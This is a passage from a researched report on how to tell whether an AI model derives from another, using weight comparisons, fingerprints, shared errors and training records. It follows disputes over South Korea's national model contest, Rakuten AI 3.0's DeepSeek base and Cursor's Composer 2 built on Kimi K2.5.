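A different tokeniser does not rule out copied weights, though. Someone who copies a model can replace its vocabulary, retrain the tables that connect tokens to the rest of the network, and keep all the other weights. In a model of Solar's dimensions, each table has 196,608 × 4,096 ≈ 805 million weights, so two tables would make up less than 2 per cent of the model. A matching tokeniser is weak evidence of copying, because developers who train from scratch often reuse a public one.

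### Comparing weights and internal representations

If both sets of weights are public, investigators can compare the large matrices in the attention layers and experts, where most of the parameters are. If the models were trained independently, the values in matching positions should be unrelated. For a matrix of a million weights, the correlation between unrelated models should be around 0.001 in size, so even 0.05 would be very hard to explain as chance.

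Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, suggested similar checks in Kukmin Ilbo's *업스테이지 '중국 AI 모델 복사' 주장에 "검증하겠다"* (2026). He would look at the variance of the weights, the absolute differences between them, and whether unusually large or small weights appear in the same positions. Similar overall distributions would be much weaker evidence. Ko later wrote that the two models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, had practically the same distribution, but he attributed this to similar architecture and training code.

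A strong match in position shows that two models share an ancestor, but investigators also need release dates or earlier checkpoints to tell which model copied the other, or whether both started from a third. Finding no match is less conclusive, because a developer can hide copying by reordering a network's internal channels consistently throughout the model. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats a simple comparison by position.

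Another approach compares how the models respond internally to the same text. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model represents requests that it has learned to refuse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. In each layer, they average the internal numbers at the last token of each request, separately for the two sets.
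3. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to a length of 1.
4. They average the results over the middle layers to get one list of numbers, the model's fingerprint.

They then compare fingerprints by cosine similarity, the measure that misled Ko. It works better here because the subtraction removes whatever the two averages have in common. Among eight independently trained models, the average similarity was below 0.01 in absolute value. Ordinary fine-tuned versions of seven base models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 against the originals, and versions that stored the weights at lower precision scored above 0.96.

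In their main experiment, Xu and Sheng matched all 76 derivative models to the correct family out of six. With a cut-off of 0.2, they also found no false matches among the eight unrelated models. But eight models make only 28 pairs, so the false-match rate could still be several per cent. In a separate experiment comparing 48 derivatives with their base models, both their method and HuRef, an earlier method that compares weights, identified all 48.

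The fingerprint weakens when a developer changes a model heavily. A Llama model from which developers had removed many weights scored only about 0.3 against other Llama derivatives. One that Xu and Sheng classify as distilled scored between 0.53 and 0.63. They attribute the lower score to distillation, which they say does not preserve the original parameters. However, the model appears to be one that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers, so it would have inherited Llama's weights. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether the method would detect distillation into a model that started from random weights.

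### Testing a model through its answers

When a company keeps its weights private, an investigator has to look in the model's answers for patterns inherited from another model. Shared mistakes are more informative than general similarity, since two good models will give the same answer to most questions.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, build their test from multiple-choice questions. They keep questions on which the original model confidently picks the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. They drop questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. Then they give the suspect model the remaining questions and count how often it chooses the original's wrong answer.

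One demonstration used Qwen2.5-7B as the original model. On 40 randomly chosen questions, a model derived from it gave the same answer as the original 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen model did so 21 times. On 40 questions selected by the researchers' method, the derived model matched 39 times and the unrelated one 10 times. The test requires the original model's probabilities for each answer option, but only ordinary text from the suspected copy.

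Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of possible ancestors. They test whether the candidate closest to the suspect model is closer than chance would allow, which they estimate by shuffling the measured distances among the candidates 1,000 times. If it is, they add that candidate to the set of suspected ancestors, remove it from the list and repeat until no remaining candidate stands out. This suits models with more than one ancestor, such as a fine-tuned version of a model that was itself fine-tuned from another.

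Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the final set contains every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time. They do not guarantee that the set excludes unrelated models. Their calculation of chance also assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally far from the suspect model. An unrelated model trained on much of the same text as the suspect could be closer than the others and end up in the set.

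The table compares these results with those of *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a suspect model keeps the original's preferences between pairs of tokens.

| Study | What investigators need from the suspect | Models tested | Correct matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Sheng | Internal representations | 76 derivatives from 6 families | 100% | None among 8 unrelated models |
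| Zhang and colleagues | Text answers | 56 models in 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Next-token predictions | 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters | All ancestors found in 96% of tests with 2 among 50 candidates | At least 0.1 per test on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Text answers, or token probabilities where available | 5 base models and 693 variants | High | Close to zero |

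These percentages are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues set their cut-off so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs would count as matches. In a second experiment, which varied the suspects' instructions and settings, they detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs at the same false-match rate. Hu and colleagues found that the derivatives they missed had often lost much of their general ability, so a developer who evades the test by accident has probably also made the model worse. The models that Qiu and colleagues tested were less than a thirtieth of Solar's size, so the error rates may not apply to large models.

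Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate matters when investigators screen many models. Suppose they test 10,000 models, of which 100 really derive from the original. At the rates in the *Stemma* study's main experiment, they would flag about 88 of the 100 derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. More than half of the flagged models would be unrelated to the original. A test with this error rate can help investigators decide which models to examine more closely, but it should not be the only basis for a public accusation.

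Distillation or training on the same web pages can also lead two models to make the same mistakes. Matching answers can therefore support a claim that two models are related in some way, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a fine-tuned copy from a distilled model. A supplier who knows the test questions could also change its model's answers to them, though Zhang and colleagues assume that no supplier does this.

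### Evidence of training from scratch

Comparing a model with its suspected ancestors can clear it only of copying those models. To show that it copied no model at all, the developer must show how the weights developed from random numbers, which requires records that only the developer has.

Kim's strongest evidence was of this kind. He presented a graph of the model's prediction error that started high and fell gradually over three months of training, along with scores on a general knowledge test that rose over the same period. The starting point can be checked with simple arithmetic. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its average error should start near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Solar this is

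ln(196,608) ≈ 12.2.

A copied model that kept its tokeniser would start with a much lower error, because it could already predict text. If the developer had replaced the tokeniser, the error might still start high, but it would probably fall unusually fast, because the rest of the network would already be trained. Reviewers therefore need to see the early part of the curve in detail. A fine-tuned copy could also produce a smooth curve, though Dong-A Ilbo took the regular shape of Upstage's curve as a sign that the company had not brought in another model partway through.

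Computing records provide another check. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, training on 19.7 trillion tokens took

6 × 12 billion × 19.7 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Running 480 chips for 90 days gives about 1.04 million chip-hours, so each chip had to complete about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. When DeepSeek trained V3 on the older and slower H800, each chip completed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Upstage's account is therefore feasible. The government had supplied the chips, so it could check whether Upstage had used them for that long.

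A graph is easier to fake than a series of checkpoints. Upstage kept its logs with Weights & Biases, an outside company whose software records training runs, which would make them harder to fabricate after the accusation. Checkpoints are better evidence because reviewers can run them to confirm that each one has the error shown in the log, that the earliest are close to random, and that none has an unexplained resemblance to GLM. In the most demanding check, reviewers would start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. They could do this for a few short stretches at a small fraction of the cost of the whole run, but the developer would have to give them its data and training code.

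Upstage opened its records to visitors for an afternoon, which was more than most companies do, but the presentation was not an independent audit. KoreaTechDesk reported that the contest's organisers planned a further check before their evaluation in mid-January. Kim Mi-jung (2026) reported in *래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침* that Upstage had reached the contest's third round by October and was expanding from 60 servers to 120.

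Kim's definition of training from scratch also allows public code. He acknowledged that an earlier Upstage model, Solar Pro 2, did not meet the definition because it started from a model by the French company Mistral.

Solar Open may still have learned from other models' output. According to its technical report, Upstage produced 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, nearly a quarter of the pre-training total, partly with other machine-learning models. A reviewer can use logs and checkpoints to show that Solar's weights started out random, but would need records of how Upstage made the synthetic text to find out which models helped write it.

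## South Korea's national model contest and its test of independence

Solar Open was one of five entries in a contest that the South Korean government announced in June 2025 to produce home-grown rivals to the leading American and Chinese models. Officials had to decide how much a company could borrow before its model no longer counted as Korean. They specified the limit only after the companies had submitted their models, and they eliminated Naver, the country's main search company, for exceeding it.

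### How the contest works

The contest is called the Independent AI Foundation Model project. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes it as part of the country's effort to build sovereign AI. The science ministry set a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months, according to Segye Ilbo's *'독파모' 산업특화 재편*. The target rises whenever a foreign lab releases a better model, so a team can improve quickly and still fall further behind.

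Fifteen consortia applied. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop one team roughly every six months and give extra resources to the last two in 2027.

Kan and colleagues put the contest's total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took the money.

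Each model can earn 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests. In the first round, ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 users, including startup founders, tried websites built on the models. LG's K-EXAONE won with 90.2 points, compared with an average of 79.7, and received full marks from the users, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI came last and left the contest in January 2026, as the rules required. The ministry also removed Naver.

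### Naver's borrowed encoders

Naver's model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, accepts images and sound as well as text. Its language model cannot process images directly, so they first go through a separate network called a vision encoder. Such an encoder typically divides an image into small squares and calculates a list of numbers describing each one. A small adapter then converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them alongside the words of the user's question. An audio encoder does the same job for sound.

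In early January, claims spread that Naver's encoders had come from Alibaba's Qwen models. ZDNet Korea reported that the encoders' weights closely matched Qwen's by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The high correlation made this evidence much stronger than the evidence against Solar Open, whose weights had a correlation close to zero with those of the suspected original. Naver admitted using the encoders and said it had already disclosed them in its technical report and on Hugging Face.

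It was less clear whether Naver had broken a rule. According to the Asia Business Daily's *네이버도 '독자 AI 사업' 자격 논란* (2026), the ministry had asked at the project's launch for a domestic model whose developer had carried out everything from design to pre-training. The ministry had ruled out models with licensing problems and derivatives made by fine-tuning foreign models. These conditions clearly excluded a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, but they did not settle whether a team could attach a ready-made encoder to a language model it had trained itself.

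According to Kan and colleagues, the government decided what counted as independent only after the teams had submitted their models. It allowed foreign architectures but required teams to train every part, including auxiliary parts such as encoders, from newly initialised weights. The Korea Times, however, lists "self-developed architectures" among the requirements. The ministry's decisions fit Kan and colleagues' account better, since Upstage advanced even though it had kept Solar Open's design close to Chinese and American models. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an existing open model should have made efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with data it had secured independently.

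The ministry's test also had policy and ethical parts. Each team had to control its model without restrictions from an outside licence, disclose what it had used and follow open-source licence terms. The test permitted open-source tools, though some teams had faced complaints about open-source code. The SK Telecom, LG and Upstage models advanced. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, and the company called it the largest Korean model so far.

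Naver argued that the encoder was like an optic nerve and that the language model, which it had trained from scratch, was like the brain. It said it had its own vision technology and could replace the encoders at any time. It also pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio was based on OpenAI's speech recognition technology, and Qwen-Omni on Google's image recognition technology.

Naver could probably have replaced the encoders, but a new encoder would describe pictures with different numbers, so Naver would have had to retrain the adapter and perhaps part of the language model. That is much less work than pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model, which supports Naver's claim that it did not depend on Alibaba. It also makes it harder to understand why Naver didn't replace the encoders before entering a contest about independence.

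Naver had scored well enough to advance, but it accepted its exclusion and declined to reapply. It could still take on other government work, and in September 2026 the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, as The Korea Herald reported in *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

### Motif 3 and the second round

With only three teams left, the ministry reopened applications for a fourth place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, said they would not apply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). In February the ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. The Korea Herald's *Motif Technologies joins sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry chose it because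 it had designed several core modules itself and built its own models for text, images and video.

The four teams released new models in July, and on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. The ministry published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table lists the points reported by Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026) in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* alongside the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The index scores come from The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

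| Team and model | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, the ministry said, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). Motif complained that its lead of 16 index points over LG had shrunk to about four in the contest. The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the ministry appears to have simply divided each score by about four:

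47 ÷ 4 ≈ 11.8 and 31 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.8.

Motif received 11.9 points for this part. The test was worth up to 25 points, but only four points separated the best team from the worst because no contestant scored near 100 on the index.

A different conversion would have eliminated LG instead. If the ministry had given the best contestant all 25 points and the others a proportional share, SK Telecom would have finished with about 80.4 points, Upstage with 80.2, Motif with 78.9 and LG with 77.7. The ministry says it worked out the scoring with the teams in several meetings and that none of them objected to the final version.

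The user tests hurt Motif most. It scored 4.8 points less than LG in them, a wider gap than the 3.2 points between their totals. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, reports that 49 heads of AI startups awarded up to 15 of the user points and 185 members of the public awarded up to 10. Kan and colleagues object that the testers knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous companies. The organisers could easily have removed this doubt by hiding the companies' names.

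Expert review included 15 points for a model's wider impact and the team's plans to contribute to the industry. Ryu said Motif had outstanding technology but had done less well on usability and applicability. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. A ministry spending public money has good reason to consider who will use a model, but this criterion gives established companies a large advantage and is a poor measure of who can train the best model.

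Motif's rivals questioned its benchmark lead and suspected it of training for the index. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them, had announced that it was Motif 3's only data partner. The rivals told ZDNet Korea that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the partnership. Motif answered that the work was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

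According to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry therefore disregarded the allegation. This finding does not fully settle the matter, because a developer can train heavily on similar tasks without its model memorising any test questions. Motif also came last on the Korean agency's own benchmark, though its score of 12.7 out of 15 was close to the best team's 13.4.

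Motif filed a formal objection, saying it wanted an explanation and did not seek to return to the contest. The government rejected the objection on 10 September in a notice that gave no specific reasons, according to ZDNet Korea. The ministry promised to explain its decision to the company separately.

### What Motif 3 cost

Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at September 2026 prices. They do not show how they calculated this figure.

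The estimate is plausible, based on a rough check against the ministry's own figures. Ministry officials estimated that renting about 1,000 chips for one team for six months would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million), or about $7 per chip-hour. At that price, $15 million would cover nearly four months' rent for the 768 Nvidia B200 chips that Motif had access to. That fits within the time between Motif joining in February and releasing its model in July.

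The figure covers only computing, not salaries or data, but it is still broader than DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, which excluded experiments. If it is roughly right, a small team with good engineers can train a strong model from scratch for a few per cent of the contest's budget. Such a team still needs the chips, and Motif had as many as the government was then providing to each contestant.

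### A second, larger programme

The government began to doubt its plan before the second round ended. In May and June the ministry discussed with about ten experts from major AI companies whether the contest was enough. They reportedly agreed that Korea needed far more investment (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*). In July Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said he wanted a separate programme for frontier AI. The draft budget for 2027 gives this programme 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), about ten times the contest's estimated budget. Cho (2026), in *국가대표 AI '투트랙' 재편*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips.

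Ryu blamed the change on the speed of foreign progress, especially after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April, and asked what expert could have predicted such a year. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese models had been advancing when the contest began and that the government had lacked a strategy. Han has a point, because the government had tied its target to the newest foreign models from the start and could have expected that target to keep rising, even without foreseeing Mythos.

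The ministry plans to choose two of the three remaining teams in February 2027. LG has since trained K-EXAONE 2.0 further and released the result as version 2.5. LG says that the model's combined performance on 24 tests rose by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, and that its score on an office automation test rose from 16.9 to 74.6. On three of four agent tests it scored one to two points above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but it trailed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on three of the four. Lee Seung-woo (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다*, cautions that LG ran these tests itself and that V4.1-Flash is not DeepSeek's top model. The new version supports two languages, down from ten.

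Independent scores from December are much less favourable. On a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 9 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能* (2026). These scores cannot be compared with August's because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. The ratio of two index scores is a crude measure of relative ability, but A.X K2's score was about 14 per cent of the best model's, far below the 95 per cent the government wanted.

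### Should a latecomer have to be original?

Korean critics of the ministry's rule argue that it makes latecomers repeat work for little benefit. Researchers and engineers quoted in The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule* say that reusing encoders is normal practice and makes a model more reliable and quicker to build. Training large vision models from scratch takes data, chips and time that few companies have. A Naver official told the Asia Business Daily that developers build on others' work and add a little value of their own.

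Ryu answered that retraining from scratch is "the minimum condition for independence". The contest was meant to protect Korea if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew its licence. The Asia Business Daily asked whether Naver could keep its model if Alibaba withdrew permission to use Qwen. That danger seems small for encoders Naver had already downloaded under an open licence. A greater danger is that Alibaba stops releasing new encoders, as it did with the weights of its largest language model. A company that has never trained an encoder would then have to learn how.

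This argument is a better reason to require original weights than to require an original architecture. Once a lab has published a design, other developers can keep using it whatever the lab does next. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the exact shape of a transformer matters little, so requiring a new design would use up a latecomer's experiments without necessarily producing a better model. A team that trains its own weights learns to prepare data, keep a large cluster running and choose settings, all of which it can use again for its next model.

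Original design still has some value. A country that only copies architectures must wait for others to publish better ones. A team that understands its design well enough to change it can also adapt it to Korean chips or cheaper hardware. The ministry cited the modules Motif designed itself as a reason to admit the company. The expert review could award points for such work, which makes more sense than excluding every team that lacks it.

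Naver's case is the hardest to judge because the encoders were auxiliary parts and Naver had trained the language model itself. A rule against any borrowed weights is strict, but reviewers can apply it by checking training records. If they allowed some borrowed weights, they would have to decide how important each borrowed part was, and every company would argue that its part was minor. The ministry could have avoided much of the dispute by stating the rule before the teams started training.

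Some observers told The Korea Herald they doubted the ministry would have been as strict about an American encoder. The reported rule applies to any outside weights, and no team was eliminated for using an American part, so the contest doesn't show whether they were right.

Most Korean developers face no such rule. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports on 1,845 models that they published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 per cent used a Chinese base, nearly always Qwen, while 35.9 per cent used an American one and 14.9 per cent a Korean one. Developers chose the Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt, so the contest's winners will have to compete on price and ease of adaptation as well as on the origin of their weights.

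## Rakuten AI 3.0 and Cursor's Composer 2: products whose Chinese base emerged after launch

Japan also subsidises home-grown models. On 17 March 2026 the online retailer Rakuten released one of them, Rakuten AI 3.0, and users found the name DeepSeek V3 in its files the same day. Within days, a user of the American code editor Cursor found that its new in-house model, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither company had named its base model at launch.

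### What Rakuten announced and what it published

Rakuten (2025) unveiled the model in December as "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". It said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best models from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data, engineering and research, but it didn't name the models it had used. When Rakuten (2026) released the weights in March, the English announcement repeated the phrase without the word "models". Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) gave Japanese readers a plainer account, relaying that Rakuten had built on existing models from the open-source community.

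| | December announcement | March announcement | Model card | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 700 billion | about 700 billion | 671 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | about 40 billion | not given | 37 billion | 37 billion |

The rounded figures in the December announcement were accurate enough, but they obscured the match with DeepSeek, which readers would have recognized at once from "671 billion". The announcement also described three dense layers and a router that sends each token to eight experts plus a shared one, as in DeepSeek-V3, which was another clue.

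The configuration file left little doubt that Rakuten AI 3.0 used DeepSeek-V3's design. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) quotes the file's model type as "deepseek_v3" and notes that the number and width of the layers are also the same. The account rakuten-junliu, whose name suggests a Rakuten employee, uploaded a compressed version of the model, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, with a description that lists the architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

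As the Solar Open dispute showed, a shared architecture does not prove that two models share weights. But Rakuten said it had started from open-source models and fine-tuned them, so it almost certainly used DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek kept the V3 design for later models, so the file can't show which version Rakuten used. Both companies' weights are public, so a provenance test could probably identify the version too.

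Some Japanese users had become suspicious for a different reason. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026) reports that when they asked about the islands Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu, the model described China's claim as well as Japan's. This is poor evidence of a Chinese base, because a model from any country might mention both claims.

Rakuten had been much more open about its earlier models. On its page *Large Language Model*, the company says it built Rakuten AI 7B, released in March 2024, from the weights of the French model Mistral-7B-v0.1. NVIDIA's *rakutenai-7b-instruct* adds that Rakuten enlarged Mistral's vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to handle Japanese more efficiently. Rakuten derived its next large model from the 7B one, and it describes a smaller model as trained from scratch. For Rakuten AI 3.0, Rakuten's page names no base and doesn't claim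 the model was trained from scratch. The company's earlier disclosures make it harder to attribute this omission to habit.

### The missing licence notice

Rakuten released the model under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. World Journal, citing the Chinese outlet Guancha, reported that the release initially lacked DeepSeek's licence text. After users complained, Rakuten reportedly added it in a file called NOTICE, with the message "Add the permission notice" and a DeepSeek copyright line dated 2023. Rakuten had not responded publicly at that point.

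King of Computer Media makes the harsher claim that Rakuten deleted DeepSeek's licence, but the reported change shows only that Rakuten added the notice late. The delay could have been carelessness or concealment. The model card still lists only the Apache 2.0 licence and doesn't name a base model.

The terms Rakuten had to follow depend on which version of V3 it used. DeepSeek released the original weights under its own licence agreement (DeepSeek, 2023), which restricts some uses. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that the March 2025 update came under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification as long as copies keep the copyright and permission notice. The NOTICE file fixed the problem if Rakuten started from the update, but an MIT notice would not have been enough for the original weights.

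### What the Japanese subsidy paid for

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) paid part of the training cost of Rakuten AI 3.0. Japan's economy ministry runs the programme with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial technology. Rakuten (2025) announced in July that GENIAC had selected it for the third round, and described the programme as mainly providing computing support. Neither the December nor the March announcement gives the amount GENIAC paid.

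Neither announcement mentions a requirement to pre-train an original model, like the one that eliminated Naver in South Korea. The ministry does not seem to have objected to reuse in principle. Watanabe Takuya, who directs its AI industry strategy office, welcomed the model in the December announcement that credited open-source models, but may not have known the base was DeepSeek. That announcement also compared Rakuten AI 3.0 with several Japanese models that have Llama or Qwen in their names, so building on foreign weights was common and visible in Japan.

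It is also hard to tell how much training the subsidy supported. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, training a model of this size on 100 billion tokens would take

6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations,

or about 0.7 per cent of DeepSeek's pre-training run. A trillion tokens would take ten times as many. Rakuten gave no token count in either announcement, so taxpayers cannot tell whether they helped pay for a light adjustment or for substantial continued pre-training.

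The benchmark results don't show what Rakuten's data and engineering added to the base model. In December Rakuten reported a score of 8.88 on a Japanese test of 80 open-ended questions, compared with 8.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its table included no DeepSeek model, so readers can't use it to compare Rakuten's model with its base.

Reusing DeepSeek's weights suited Rakuten's business, because a retailer that wants low-cost models has little reason to repeat a pre-training run when it can download the result. Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025) reports that the company had "thousands" of Nvidia chips and an AI team of 1,000, and wanted models that could handle transactions at minimal cost. Rakuten says the new model cut costs by up to 90 per cent in trials compared with other companies' frontier models.

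### How Cursor's base became known

Cursor sells an editor in which AI models write and change code. It had mostly offered other companies' models but presented Composer 2 as its own. On launch day, a developer called Fynn posted a screenshot of a response from Cursor's servers that contained an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5. Cursor keeps Composer's weights private, so users had no configuration file to check.

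Cursor quickly confirmed the finding. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, attributed only about a quarter of the final model's computing to the base and the rest to Cursor's own training. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to see Kimi "provide the foundation", and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under an authorised commercial partnership. The complaint was therefore only about disclosure. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer about future models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

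Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then explained the choice. It names three candidates, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor tested how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a long series of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. DeepSeek did best at tracking edits and predicting code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall, with the best score for programming knowledge, and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

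Cursor trained Composer 2 in two stages. It first continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely imitated the real editor and had the same tools.

Cursor trained Composer 2 with a reinforcement learning method derived from DeepSeek's published group relative policy optimisation, but it does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. When all attempts at a task are equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would exaggerate small differences, such as those in style or length. Moonshot trained the base model, Kimi K2.5, which uses latent attention, a design that DeepSeek also published.

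### What a share of compute measures

Robinson attributed the large difference in performance between Composer 2 and Kimi to the compute share. Techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) quotes him as adding, "This is why evals are very different." The share is a rough measure of effort, and it depends on what one counts.

If training the base took a quarter of the total computing, Cursor's part took three times as much as the base. Sanger described the extra training as "a 4× scale-up", which Synopticon Research notes could mean either that the total was four times the base's computing or that Cursor added four times the base's computing. On the second reading, the base's share would be a fifth.

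Cursor's part could be very large in absolute terms. The original Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train. If B were that size, Cursor would have used about 9 × 10²⁴, nearly as many as DeepSeek needed to pre-train V4-Pro. But Cursor's technical report does not give the share or explain how the company calculated it. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and outsiders do not know whether Cursor counted that. They also do not know whether B includes the training of K2 before it became K2.5.

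The successor shows how the share can change while the base stays the same. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and this time it named Kimi openly and put its own share at 85 per cent. If Cursor counted in the same way both times, the new total is

B ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7B,

of which Cursor supplied about 5.7B, nearly twice as much as for Composer 2. The base's share fell from 25 to 15 per cent, but Composer 2.5 depends on Moonshot's weights just as much as its predecessor did.

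Compute is also a poor guide to capability because its returns diminish. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error falls by a similar proportion each time compute doubles. Going from 10²¹ operations to 3 × 10²⁴ takes between 11 and 12 doublings, and quadrupling that total takes only two more. If all the compute had gone into the same kind of training, the first quarter would have brought most of the improvement.

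Cursor's training was of a different kind, though, and its effect varied widely from test to test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its maker | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4's score of 63.9 on this benchmark, while Kimi's score was 59 per cent of Composer 2's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests how well models fix problems in public software projects, Kimi's score was 88 per cent of Composer 2's in Cursor's test and 99 per cent by Moonshot's own figure. Composer 2 therefore gained most over Kimi on the test that most resembles Cursor's product and its training environment. That gain benefits Cursor's customers, but it is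 weaker evidence that Cursor made the model better at programming in general.

Even these ratios do not show how much credit each company deserves, because Cursor's training could not have worked without a capable base model. A model with random weights would fail every programming task, leaving reinforcement learning with no successful attempts to reinforce. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were serious alternatives to Kimi, but Cursor needed someone's pre-trained model. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing, which will better show what it can do without Moonshot.

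### Thomson Reuters names its base, in some places

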